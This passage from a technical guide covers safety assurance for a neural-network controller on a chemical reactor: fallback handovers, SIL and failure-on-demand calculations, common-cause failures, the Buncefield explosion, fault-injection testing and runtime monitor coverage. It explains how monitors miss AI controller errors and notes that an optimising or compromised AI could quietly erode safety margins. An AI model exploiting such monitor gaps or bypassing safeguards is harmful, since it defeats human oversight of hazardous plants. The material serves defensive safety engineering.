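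The second-try feature would suit the reactor better than the borrowed lane estimate. The safety software could send the learned controller a 75% upper limit on feed and request a new pair of setpoints. If the second attempt took a full control cycle, it would add a minute of delay and lower the switching threshold to 88.0 °C.

### How a handover can fail

A fallback that worked when the plant was new may not work years later. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system responds, so that the original Simplex design no longer works for it. Slow wear can do the same. Suppose deposits cut the jacket's heat removal by 20%. At 100% feed and 68% coolant, which the joint limit still permits, the surplus heat would grow from 60 to 148 kW and the vessel would warm by almost 3 °C a minute. Even if the fallback could still stop the rise in four minutes,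 the switching threshold would drop from 89.2 °C to about 82 °C, so a handover at 86 °C would end in a trip.

The fallback is especially likely to go out of date because it is idle most of the time. Operators notice when the active controller performs badly, but the fallback can still have settings for a jacket that engineers replaced three years ago without anyone noticing. The review after any plant change should therefore include the fallback's settings and the switching threshold.

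Switching can happen too late even when the monitor is fast. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems with Simplex*, point out that existing methods for designing backup controllers don't set a deadline for correcting an unsafe course. A proof that the temperature will eventually return to 80 °C gives little information about how long the vessel will spend at 94 °C, where a noisy reading could set off the trip. The engineer should specify a recovery time as well as a temperature limit, and test both.

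The handover must also work when the learned controller's computer has crashed. The pendulum's decision logic switches to the fallback if it receives no fresh output from the network. At the reactor, the fallback should likewise take over by default, so that the learned controller keeps control only while the decision logic actively permits it. The plant then reverts to conventional control if the decision logic loses power.

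Some plants cannot reach a safe state quickly. Bansal's cars and the rover can brake to a halt within seconds and are reasonably safe once stopped. But stopping a cooling system may cause overheating, so its fallback has to keep running the process. The reactor is an intermediate case, because stopping the feed helps unless the vessel already holds enough unreacted material to overwhelm full cooling.

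In that situation the handover is too late at any temperature, so the limit has to apply earlier, to the amount of unreacted material. Engineers can estimate this amount by comparing the reactant fed so far with the heat released, and set the decision logic to switch while the jacket can still remove the heat that all of it would release. If a start-up or product change can't meet that condition, the learned controller shouldn't run during it.

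### When the fallback is a person

Adelard expects a person to take over in most cases, but questions whether operators will have the time, experience and knowledge to recognise wrong information from an AI, particularly as owners may install AI to raise throughput or employ less skilled staff. Employing less skilled staff would remove the skills the fallback depends on.

Ung's students averaged 174 seconds for one fault when the diagnosis was wrong. If an operator at the reactor needed that long on top of the two-minute delay, the vessel would warm by another 3.5 °C and, by the threshold formula, the handover would have to start at 85.7 °C. A safety limit must also allow for operators who are slower than average. If one needed ten minutes instead, the handover would have to start at 77.2 °C, which is below the normal running temperature. A person is therefore not a credible fallback for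 this reactor's fastest upsets, but may be for changes that take hours, such as a slowly fouling jacket.

Operators also get little practice at taking over. If the learned controller fails twice a year and five crews share the work, each crew takes over about once every two and a half years. These situations may also be the hardest to handle, because they tend to fall outside the controller's training, which makes regular manual practice even more important.

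Adelard distinguishes controlling an error (stopping it from causing more harm) from explaining it and correcting its cause. A good takeover procedure lets the operator control an error without having to diagnose or fix it first. At the reactor, one switch could cut the feed, open the coolant and disconnect the learned controller, and the operator could then work out what had happened. The switch needs to start the same automatic fallback that the decision logic uses. If it only switched the two setpoints to manual while the temperature was rising, the operator would have to take over control of the reactor within a minute or two.

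### Whether a conventional fallback is possible

Adelard expects people to take over because owners use AI for tasks that conventional systems can't do, so a conventional substitute is unlikely to exist.

The objection doesn't apply to a Simplex design, because the fallback only has to keep the plant safe, not do the same job as the AI controller. The reactor's temperature controller can't find the most productive combination of feed and coolant, but it can hold the vessel below 95 °C at a lower output. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides on Sha's work, describes the simple part as highly reliable but lower in performance.

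This reply succeeds when engineers can separate safety from performance. They largely can for the reactor, because temperature matters most and an ordinary thermometer measures it. The reply is less convincing when recognising the danger is itself difficult. For example, the conventional detector used as a simple substitute in Bansal's cars is guaranteed to find obstacles that are tall enough for their distance, which sets a maximum safe speed, but it can't tell what they are.

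A process plant can lose the separation too. Suppose the learned controller increases production by running the vessel at 91 °C, which is above the latest switching temperature. The fallback could then no longer be guaranteed to prevent a trip, and the owner would have to give up the extra product or accept that every serious mistake by the learned controller places a demand on the trip. Before investing in a learned controller, the owner should check how much of the expected gain is achievable inside the fallback's recoverable region.

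A learned estimate of something the plant can't measure raises the same difficulty. If the network infers the reactant concentration from other readings, a fallback without that estimate must be designed for the worst plausible concentration, which shrinks the recoverable region. Letting the fallback use the estimate would enlarge the calculated region, but one wrong estimate could then cause both controllers to act wrongly. Bansal and colleagues rule out such sharing in their design. It would be better to give the reactor a concentration sensor that the fallback can read directly, even if the sensor is slow.

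## Independent safety systems and how much risk they remove

If the learned controller makes a dangerous mistake and the fallback can't recover the reactor, the independent trip has to stop the feed at 95 °C. The trip's sensor, logic and valve can also fail, often without anyone noticing until the plant needs them. An assessor therefore has to estimate how likely the trip is to fail and how often the plant will need it.

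### How the standards rate a trip

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and manufacturers use it to certify their products. IEC 61511 adapts it for companies that design and run process plants. Both rate individual safety functions, such as stopping the feed at 95 °C, rather than the whole safety system. They define four safety integrity levels (SILs), and *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) gives the range for each. The middle column applies when demands come less than once a year on average, and the right-hand column applies when they come more often.

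| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 to 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.1 to 1 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.001 to 0.01 |

A higher level also brings stricter rules for hardware, software and working procedures, because these numbers leave out some kinds of failure. Markussen and colleagues explain that safety standards don't calculate the chance of a software fault but treat it as negligible if the developers followed very strict methods. They admit that this simplification is open to criticism. The numbers also don't cover cases where the trip works but its action isn't enough, which may happen if the vessel already holds too much unreacted material.

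In the 1980s many engineers objected to programmable logic in trips for reasons that now apply to neural networks. Lundteigen lists several of them: software was less transparent than hardwired relays, its faults could stay hidden for years, and people could change it too easily. The industry responded with agreed methods for developing and checking such software, and IEC 61508 first appeared in 1998. But Myklebust and colleagues point out that existing functional safety standards don't cover the extra stages a trained network inside a safety function would need, such as preparing data, training, and watching for drift. For now, the reactor's trip should keep its conventional logic.

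### The limit on credit for basic control

The reactor's monitors, command limits and fallback controller would normally run in the basic process control system. According to the *Functional Safety Podcast* from the safety consultancy Kenexis, IEC 61511 lets an owner claim that this system reduces risk by a factor of at most 10, which means the owner must assume it fails at least one time in ten.

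The cap is low, at a factor of 10, because ordinary control equipment isn't developed with the standard's strict methods. Markussen and colleagues say that an owner must assume a function on this equipment will have a dangerous hidden fault more than once every ten years. To claim more risk reduction, the owner has to develop the function to a safety integrity level (SIL) or rely on independent safeguards. The same cap applies to a safeguard that a person has to activate.

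Suppose the learned controller makes one dangerous mistake a year. If the monitor and fallback together reduce demands on the trip by the full factor of 10, the trip has to act once every ten years. The reduction may be smaller. The monitor whose coverage fell to 65% because it shared the controller's training data misses 35% of failures, so it cuts demands by a factor of less than three even if the fallback always works.

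Kenexis also describes a rule that at most two items from the basic control system can count in any one accident scenario. If a bad setpoint from that system starts the sequence, it would count as one item and the fallback controller as the other. The operator's alarm runs in the same system, so it would then get no credit for reducing risk.

These limits still apply with hot standby, in which a spare processor runs the same program and takes over if the main one breaks down. Kenexis warns that this isn't the kind of redundancy the standard requires. Two copies of the same neural network, given the same readings, would output the same dangerous setpoints.

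### The chance that the trip fails

Suppose one channel of the trip, meaning its sensor, logic and valve together, develops hidden dangerous failures at a rate λ of 2 in a million per hour. A proof test every τ = 8,760 hours, or one year, reveals any such failure, and technicians repair it at once. At time t after a test, the chance that the channel has already failed is

1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt

This rises in an almost straight line from zero just after a test to λτ = 0.0175 just before the next one. The average is half the final value:

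PFD = λτ/2 = 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0088

PFD is the average probability of failure on demand. The trip would fail on about one demand in 114, which is just inside the SIL 2 range.

### More demands on the same trip

The trip prevents most but not all accidents. The rate of unprotected events, in which the plant needs the trip but the trip doesn't act, is the demand rate multiplied by the trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD).

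| Demands on the trip | Unprotected events a year | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | 0.0009 | About 1,100 years |
| One a year | 0.009 | About 110 years |

A learned controller that causes ten times as many demands therefore makes runaways ten times as frequent, even though the trip itself is unchanged.

Multiplying the demand rate by the average probability of failure overestimates accidents when demands are frequent. At ten demands a year it would give 0.088 events a year, but the channel develops only 0.0175 hidden failures a year, and each can cause at most one accident because the accident reveals it. The frequency of hidden failures then matters more than the average probability, so the standard switches to a frequency measure above one demand a year. On that high-demand measure, the reactor's trip, with two dangerous failures per million hours, rates only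 SIL 1. A controller that pushed demands past one a year would therefore lower the trip's rating even if the trip itself were unchanged.

### Running closer to the limit

An optimiser can increase production by using up a safety margin. Suppose the reactor makes more product at 83 °C than at 80 °C. Suppose also that, even with the fallback controller in place, upsets push the vessel at least 12 °C above its target once a year and at least 15 °C above it once in ten years. Raising the target from 80 °C to 83 °C reduces the upset needed to reach the 95 °C trip from 15 °C to 12 °C, so demands on the trip increase from once in ten years to once a year.

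Steadier control can offset this. If the learned controller made every upset a fifth smaller, a 15 °C upset would shrink to 12 °C, and the reactor could run at 83 °C and still have one demand in ten years. The owner could instead stay at 80 °C and have fewer demands. A supplier who promises both higher output and fewer trips should show how much of the improvement goes to each.

Markussen and colleagues advise training an AI not to challenge the trip limits, to avoid unnecessary shutdowns. Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, warns that a compromised AI could erode a plant's margin through small changes that each look plausible. A reward that favours production could have the same effect without an attacker. Both sources give arguments rather than trip counts. Zhou and Matias come closer to evidence with simulations in which a predictive controller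 with an outdated model tripped the reactor and the conventional design didn't. The simulations show that an optimising controller can raise the demand rate after the plant changes, but not how often this happens in service.

Trip records take years to settle the question at a particular plant. The chance of a first year without a trip is 90% if demands average one in ten years, and still 37% if they average one a year. The owner will learn more from more frequent events, such as alarms at 90 °C and handovers to the fallback, if someone counted them before the plant installed the learned controller.

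### Why a second channel helps less than expected

An owner might answer a higher demand rate with a second trip channel, so that either channel can stop the feed. If the two failed independently, the chance that both had failed by time t would be (λt)². Its average over the year is

(λτ)²/3 = 0.0001

which is about 86 times better than a single channel. But some events disable both channels together. Engineers call the share of failures that strike this way the beta factor, β, and include it as follows:

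PFD = ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

With β at 10%, this gives 0.00008 + 0.00088 = 0.00096. The second channel reduces the trip's probability of failure by a factor of about nine, and shared failures account for 91% of the remaining risk. A third identical channel would reduce only the 0.00008 that comes from independent failures.

| Share of failures that disable both channels | PFD with two channels |
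|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0001 |
| 5% | 0.0005 |
| 10% | 0.0010 |
| 15% | 0.0014 |
| 40% | 0.0035 |

A runtime monitor can lose most of its value in the same way. Take a monitor that checks the reactor's temperature against a limit but reads the learned controller's own thermometer. When that thermometer sticks at 78 °C, the monitor always fails along with the controller. Suppose 20% of the controller's dangerous failures begin with the thermometer and the monitor misses 5% of the others. It then misses

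0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24

of all failures, and so cuts demands on the trip by a factor of only about four. Now give the monitor a thermometer of its own, and suppose that 15% of thermometer faults affect both instruments. The monitor would miss about 8% of all failures, a reduction of about 13, which is more than IEC 61511 lets the owner claim.

Sharing the thermometer with the trip would be worse. A stuck reading would start the upset and keep the trip from detecting it, so the trip's probability of failure in that sequence would be 1, however good its valve. Even separate sensors may not be enough. Markussen and colleagues say the sensors must measure enough to define the plant's safe conditions before an owner can argue that AI in the control function won't affect safety. A thermometer alone may not do this at the reactor, because it can't measure unreacted material.

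### What plants have recorded

Common-cause failures are more frequent in service than designers have assumed. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF ran the reviews, and specialists from each site helped classify the failures. The table gives the number of hidden dangerous failures per hour in service and compares the earlier beta factor with the newly suggested one.

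| Equipment | Hidden failures | Failures per million hours | Earlier β | Suggested β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 11.1 | 5% | 12% |
| Level transmitters | 54 | 4.4 | 6% | 15% |
| Pressure transmitters | 44 | 1.4 | 6% | 15% |
| Temperature transmitters | 3 | 0.2 | 6% | 15% |

A trip with one temperature transmitter and one valve from this table would have about 11.3 hidden failures per million hours, not counting its logic. With a yearly test, its PFD is about 0.05, nearly six times the 0.0088 calculated above, so it reaches only SIL 1. Almost all of that PFD comes from the valve, so a better transmitter would hardly help. Adding a second shut-off valve, with β at 12%, would lower the total PFD to about 0.009.

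The reactor may tolerate a slower valve than these installations could. In 153 of the 266 failures in one large group of the shutdown valves, the valve closed too slowly. In only about 100 did it fail to move as required. At 5 °C a minute, the reactor heats from the trip at 95 °C to runaway at 110 °C in three minutes. If a slow valve still closes well within that time, the single-valve PFD falls to about 0.02, which is still SIL 1.

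Some of the shared causes explain why duplicating equipment often reduces risk less than expected. Eleven valves failed to close because someone had fitted a type that opens on failure where the process needed one that closes. Another 19 closed too slowly because their hydraulic connections were poorly designed. A second valve of the same type or with the same connections would have had the same fault.

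The beta factors are uncertain. Of the 54 level transmitter failures, 13 occurred in three shared events, which disabled nine, two and two instruments. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a beta factor of 24%, while two other formulas that Hauge and colleagues tried give 13% and 18%. For shutdown valves, the estimates ranged from 5% at one installation to 40% at another. The temperature transmitters had no shared failures, so their 15% is based on other instruments. Designers can find updated beta factors, based on much more operating experience, in the *PDS Data Handbook 2021*.

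Rahimi and Rausand (2013), in *Monitoring human and organizational factors influencing common-cause failures of safety-instrumented system*, note that designers set the beta factor by answering a list of questions. The answers can go out of date as staff, contractors and procedures change. Norwegian regulations require "sufficient independence" between safeguards, but Hauge and colleagues found that sites gave shared failures little attention. Staff had recorded many of them as separate faults, even when the same fault appeared in repeated tests. The regulator's programme on risk trends didn't collect specific data on them either. An owner who wants a reliable beta factor will therefore need to review the plant's maintenance records.

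### Buncefield, 2005

On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing by pipeline into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. A gauge showed the tank's level in the control room and drove three alarms. An independent switch should have closed the inlet valves if the level rose too high. The safety and environment regulators, together called the Competent Authority, published the official account, *Buncefield*, in 2011.

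At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck. The supervisors relied on alarms to control the filling, but none sounded because the screen showed a steady level below all three alarm points. The switch didn't trigger either. Petrol began to overflow at 5:37, and soon after 6:00 the vapour exploded. Nobody died, but the explosion injured more than 40 people and the fire lasted five days.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, a rate of about 50 failures a year. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and they didn't always log the fault. Not every failure would have led to an overfilled tank, but an assessor could no longer have assumed that demands on the switch would be rare.

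The switch failed because of the way people tested it. Testers raised a small lever to simulate a full tank, but lowering the lever disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to keep the lever horizontal between tests. The installers seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering and left it off, so the lever could stay in or fall to the disabled position after a test. The Institution of Chemical Engineers adds that maintenance tests had found the switch working, while operating staff said it did not work.

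The gauge and the switch used different mechanisms, but the company that maintained the gauge had also installed the switch. The company never found out why the gauge kept sticking or what the padlock was for, and the site's managers didn't know how often the gauge failed. An analyst who considered only the hardware would have treated the gauge and the switch as independent.

Comparing the gauge's level reading with the rise expected during filling could have revealed that the gauge was stuck, much as a heat balance can reveal the reactor's stuck thermometer. The Competent Authority says that later versions of the gauge system could raise an alarm when the two disagreed. JRC, the European Commission's research centre, reports that the installed version already had a similar function, but it appeared not to be set up correctly for Tank 912. Either way, the supervisors had no working check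 during the two and a half hours before the overflow.

### Bypasses and overdue tests

The formula λτ/2 assumes that every proof test takes place on time, finds every hidden failure and leaves the trip working. A test can leave a safeguard disabled, as at Buncefield. If one test in 100 does this and nobody notices until the next test, the PFD rises by 0.01, which more than doubles the reactor's 0.0088. Testing more often doesn't reduce this added 0.01, because every test carries the same risk. A second person should confirm after each test that the trip is back in service.

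Partial tests leave some failures hidden. A technician might inject a false temperature signal, for example, which exercises the logic and the valve but not the thermometer. Suppose the yearly test finds 90% of hidden failures and the rest remain until an overhaul every ten years. The average becomes

0.9 × 0.0088 + 0.1 × 0.088 = 0.017

which takes the trip out of the SIL 2 range.

Late tests have a similar effect. The reactor's trip reaches the SIL 2 limit of 0.01 when the interval between tests is 10,000 hours, so its yearly test can be only about seven weeks late. Markussen and colleagues warn that owners may use AI analysis of equipment data to justify longer intervals, which would leave dangerous faults hidden for longer. That argument is sound only if the analysis detects the same faults as the proof test, which is difficult for equipment such as a shut-off valve that stays open all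 year and produces little data about whether it will close.

A bypass deliberately stops the trip from acting, usually for maintenance. The fraction of the year spent in bypass adds directly to the PFD, so about three days a year in bypass doubles the reactor's figure. Tank 911 at Buncefield operated without a working switch for at least nine months, so the PFD for that year was at least 0.75. Tank 912 stayed in use for about three months in 2004 after staff learned that its previous switch was broken.

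The danger of a bypass also depends on how often the controller creates a demand on the trip. During a one-week bypass, the chance of a demand is about 0.2% if demands come once in ten years, but about 2% if they come once a year. Lundteigen says that owners must put other measures in place whenever a safety function is out of service. At the reactor, the operator could hand control to the fallback and reduce the feed before anyone bypasses the trip. Plant software can enforce part of this by letting the learned controller run only while the trip has no active bypass and its proof test is in date. The learned controller must have no access to the bypass or the proof-test date, since Koelemij advises that AI should never be able to change trip settings or bypass a safeguard.

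## Testing the safeguards, and retesting after changes

An assessor can take a failure rate for the trip's shut-off valve from other plants' maintenance records. No such records exist for the reactor's monitors, safety filter and fallback controller, because engineers designed them for this one plant. The owner has to test them to produce evidence of their reliability, then decide how much of that evidence still applies after somebody retrains the controller or replaces a thermometer.

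### The order of tests

Testing starts with the parts that are simple enough to prove correct, such as the joint limit f ≤ c + 20. If both setpoints move in whole percentage points, there are only 101 × 71 = 7,171 combinations of feed and coolant, and a program can check that the filter's output obeys the limit for every one. For rules about timing, *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes tools that generate a monitor automatically from a formal statement of the requirement. Proof covers only what the software does with its inputs, so it can't show that the heat figures behind the joint limit are right or that the coolant valve opens when it should.

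Simulation comes next, because it lets engineers test the safeguards together. Suppose the filter enforces the limit f ≤ c + 32, so the temperature can rise by at most 1.2 °C a minute, and the heat-balance monitor has its usual alarm limit of 1.2 °C. If the controller's sensor sticks at 78 °C, the controller raises feed and cuts coolant until the filter stops it. The heat balance then predicts a rise of 1.2 °C in the next minute, but the reading stays at 78 °C. The mismatch equals the alarm limit but doesn't exceed it, so this monitor doesn't raise an alarm as the vessel warms towards the trip. Each safeguard would have passed a test by itself. A running total of the mismatches, like the one that detects slow drift, would raise the alarm within about four minutes.

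Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that strong test results for the learned component don't establish that the complete system will stay within its limits or fail safely. Simulation is the cheapest way to test the complete system, but it can't reveal errors in the simulator.

In the third stage, the flow controllers, network and decision logic that the plant will use run against a simulated reactor, with a computer supplying the temperatures. Engineers can inject faults that are awkward to simulate. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a test bench for automated driving that delays sensor data, shifts a sensor's assumed position and flips individual bits in the processors. For the reactor, the equivalents would be a late temperature reading, a badly calibrated thermometer and a corrupted setpoint. Engineers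 should also measure how long detection and switching take when the network is busy, because the latest safe handover temperature depends on that delay. The simulated reactor still can't reproduce plant faults that nobody knows about, such as an undiscovered sticky valve.

Shadow running exposes the monitors to the plant's real noise, so it is the best source of evidence about false alarms before the controller takes over. It provides little evidence about whether the monitors catch dangerous mistakes. If the learned controller makes two a year, a month of shadow running has only a 15% chance of including one.

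The supervised live trial is the first test in which the controller must respond to the results of its own commands on the real plant. The owner can begin with one product, a narrow operating envelope and an operator who has no other duties. Waiting for the safeguards to act would take too long, so operators should trigger handovers deliberately while the vessel is steady at 80 °C. Sixty handovers without a failure would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of handovers from steady running fail, but would not show how often handovers fail in other conditions. Evidence that the fallback can recover an overheated reactor has to come from the earlier stages, because nobody should overheat a real one to test this.

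### Running a fault-injection test

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault and recording what the safeguards do. The tester has to specify which variable to corrupt, what false value to give it, what condition starts the fault and how long it lasts. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021), which compared monitors for simulated insulin delivery, combined these choices to produce 882 faults for each patient scenario. One test for the reactor might hold the temperature reading at 78 °C for 20 minutes, starting when feed passes 70%.

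A fault can take effect without challenging the safeguards. *EAST* (2026), which tests AI that acts through a physical body, ran 1,600 simulations with injected faults. In 699 of them, the system broke at least one safety requirement. In another 531, it faced the intended challenge and broke none. In the other 370, the fault never produced the intended challenge and no requirement was broken. A tester who counted every run without a violation as a success would report 901 successes, but 41% of those runs would not have tested the safeguards as intended.

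*EAST* also repeated each run without the fault, to check that the test equipment didn't report violations of its own, and then replayed the faulty run to check that it gave the same result. A reactor test needs one more run, with the fault present and the safeguards off. If the simulated vessel never gets near 95 °C in that run, the safeguards had nothing to prevent and the test shouldn't count as a demand.

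The timing of a fault also matters. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) places its faults near the points where a vehicle is about to lose its last chance to recover. At the reactor, a sensor that sticks at the top of the operating envelope leaves the fallback much less time to act than one that sticks at 80 °C.

Few published studies inject faults into a system that has a learned component, a monitor and a fallback. The runway system that He and Schumann tested comes close. A camera on an unmanned aircraft's wing sends images to a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. Two networks made noticeably different errors when tested alone, but both worked satisfactorily once connected to the controller.

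The injected fault was a patch of dirt on the camera lens that blocked part of the image. In each run, the aircraft taxied down a simulated runway for about three minutes. The position of the dirt varied between runs. To save time, a statistical model of the earlier results was used to select the most informative tests. The first network performed very well overall but failed when the dirt was in certain positions. The second performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt.

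He and Schumann used this map of good and bad positions to write switching rules. When dirt appears in a position that the first network can't handle, the monitor switches to the second. If neither network is adequate, it switches to a conventional fallback. A similar rule for blurred images triggers a switch only after the blur has lasted ten seconds.

The experiment is a good argument for varying every detail of a fault, because the first network would have passed a single test with dirt in a harmless place. It is much weaker evidence that the monitor works. He and Schumann don't report how often the monitor detected the dirt or how often a switch kept the aircraft on course. The rules also came from the runs that had revealed the bad positions, so measuring their coverage would require new runs.

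### Artificial faults and the controller's own mistakes

Injected faults mostly imitate broken equipment, but a learned controller can also choose a dangerous pair of setpoints while every sensor and processor works perfectly. No list of equipment faults includes that mistake. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) identifies a similar gap in the computing systems that run AI, between the failures researchers have analysed and the faults injection tools can produce.

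Random faults can also be too easy a test. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025) trained simulated cars with random errors in their readings of other cars' positions and speeds. It then trained a second AI to choose the most disruptive error for each situation, and the cars tolerated these errors poorly. A learned reactor controller isn't designed to defeat its monitor, but its mistakes cluster where its training was poor, and a search for the worst conditions is more likely than random testing to find those places.

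Designers can also fit a monitor to the faults they have seen. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), an AI coding agent wrote monitors for 40 programs that play the video game Seaquest. It wrote some from a plain request and others after receiving up to three recordings of the program failing after a change to the game. The monitors written with recordings missed 4% of failures under the kinds of change recorded and 14% of all 295 failures. Those written without recordings missed 18% and 25%. The recordings therefore helped even with unfamiliar changes, but a test limited to familiar changes would have put these monitors' miss rate at less than a third of the overall figure.

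An owner can reduce this bias by collecting the controller's own mistakes. Versions saved early in training make many, and an automated search in the simulator can find more. Someone other than the monitor's designer should choose the final test faults and keep some kinds of fault secret until the design is complete.

### How much failure-free testing a claim needs

Suppose a safeguard fails on a fraction p of demands. If the demands are independent, the chance that it handles n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true fraction is below p, the owner needs a run of successes so long that a safeguard no better than p would complete it at most 5% of the time:

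(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

To support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 demands with 95% confidence, the safeguard must handle 2,995 demands without a failure (2.9957 / 0.0010005 = 2,994.2, rounded up). The required number of demands is approximately 3/p, where p is the claimed limit on the probability of failure per demand.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Demands without failure | Time at one demand a month |
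|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 10 | 29 | 2.4 years |
| Fewer than 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 years |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 years |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2,500 years |

The first row is the most that IEC 61511 lets an owner claim for safeguards in the basic control system, and a plant could just about reach it through operating experience. Any higher claim needs artificial demands. If each demand takes ten minutes on a test bench with real control hardware, 2,995 of them take about three weeks.

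A good safeguard can also fail the test. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000 demands has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 2,995. After a single failure, the owner needs about 4,740 demands in total to make the same claim, provided nobody changes the safeguard. If engineers fix the fault, they must restart the count because the earlier results apply to a different version.

Littlewood and Rushby set two conditions for this kind of evidence. The tests must include each kind of demand as often as it occurs in real operation, and the tester must have a reliable way to tell success from failure. The first condition is harder to meet for a learned controller. Suppose 5% of real demands involve a build-up of unreacted material and the fallback fails on 10% of those. Its overall failure rate is at least 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, five times the claimed limit. If the test bench never simulates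 the build-up, the fallback could pass all 2,995 tests.

This conflicts with the usual aim of testing, which is to find faults. Adelard notes that test data should represent the cases of concern and may contain a different mix from the training data. Such data helps find weaknesses, but the results can't be used directly in the formula. The owner needs one set of tests that concentrates on difficult conditions and another that follows the expected mix. For a new controller, the expected mix is a guess until the live trial.

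### A simple monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby offer a way to make stronger claims than testing alone can support. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. One is hardwired and far simpler than the other, which contains about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to call it free of faults. The software system was allowed to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000.

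Normally an assessor can't multiply the failure probabilities of two such systems, because some demands are harder than others. If the first system fails, the demand is probably a hard one, so the second is more likely to fail too. Littlewood and Rushby call the simple system channel B. They avoid this problem by using the probability p_B that channel B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand, rather than its probability of failing on a particular demand.

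- If B is perfect, the pair can't fail.
- If B is imperfect, they assume the worst, that it fails every time the complex channel A does.
- B either has a design fault or doesn't, whatever demand comes next. Knowing that it has one gives no information about whether A will fail on that demand.

The chance that both fail is therefore at most p_A × p_B, where p_A is A's probability of failure on demand. With p_A at 0.001 and p_B at 0.01, the pair fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000.

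For a monitor that watches a continuously working controller, a failure rate replaces p_A:

rate of undetected failures ≤ M + f × p_B

Here f is how often the controller fails dangerously, and M covers failures of anything the two share, such as a sensor. If the learned controller makes one dangerous mistake a year and p_B is 0.001, the second term equals one undetected mistake per 1,000 years.

The bound applies only if the monitor is simple enough for a claim of perfection to be believable, is backed by a proof or thorough analysis, and has no failures in its final tests. A single failure in those tests invalidates the claim, and Littlewood and Rushby say that the channel must then be replaced entirely. At the reactor, a check of measured feed against measured coolant might qualify. An out-of-distribution detector wouldn't, because its alarm limit is a compromise that lets some failures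 through even when the software works as designed.

The bound also leaves out hardware breakdowns, which alone cause the single-channel trip calculated earlier to fail on about 1 demand in 114.

Assessors' doubts can also break the independence. If they see A fail in a test, they may wonder whether the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. For a pair of protection systems, Littlewood and Rushby represent such shared doubts with an extra term, C, which gives a bound of about C + p_A × p_B. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a plausible value for C. In the example above, that doubles the bound to 2 in 100,000, and further improvement to either channel could at best halve it. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose chance of failure is negligible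 but not zero.

### When the monitor checks the wrong thing

A monitor that meets its requirements can still do harm if the requirements are wrong. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in May 1997. A monitor checked the aircraft's data connections and treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank for a while as they tried to recover.

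Perfection in their sense means only that the monitor correctly checks the property it was built to check. How well that property matches real danger varies from one situation to the next, so they treat the match as a matter of reliability. Suppose the reactor's monitor enforces f ≤ c + 20 and has a 0.001 chance of being imperfect, and 5% of the controller's dangerous mistakes never break that rule because the jacket is fouled or the vessel already holds too much unreacted material. The monitor then misses up to 0.001 + 0.05 = 5.1% of dangerous mistakes. At one dangerous mistake a year, that is one undetected mistake in about 20 years, compared with one in 1,000 years if imperfection were the only cause. A better proof of the software would hardly change the 20-year figure.

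Testing can reveal this error only if the tester judges each run by its outcome. A test that defines failure as "feed exceeded coolant plus 20" uses the monitor's own rule, so the monitor will appear to catch every failure. The simulator should instead record whether the vessel would have reached 95 °C. Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking the monitored property from the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe, rather than from the controller's software requirements, which may contain the mistake the monitor is supposed to catch.

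### How retraining can reduce coverage

Retraining the controller doesn't change whether the monitor has a design fault, so p_B stays the same. But retraining can change the share of dangerous mistakes that the monitor's rule doesn't cover, because that share depends on which mistakes the controller makes.

Suppose engineers run a controller through a fixed set of simulated conditions before and after retraining.

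| | Dangerous failures | Caught by the monitor | Missed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| After retraining | 20 | 8 | 12 | 40% |

The controller now fails a fifth as often, but the plant is slightly less safe because retraining mostly removed failures that the monitor could catch. The old coverage figure would predict 20 × 0.1 = 2 missed failures, but the monitor misses 12. With 20 failures, the retrained controller is an improvement only if coverage stays above 50%.

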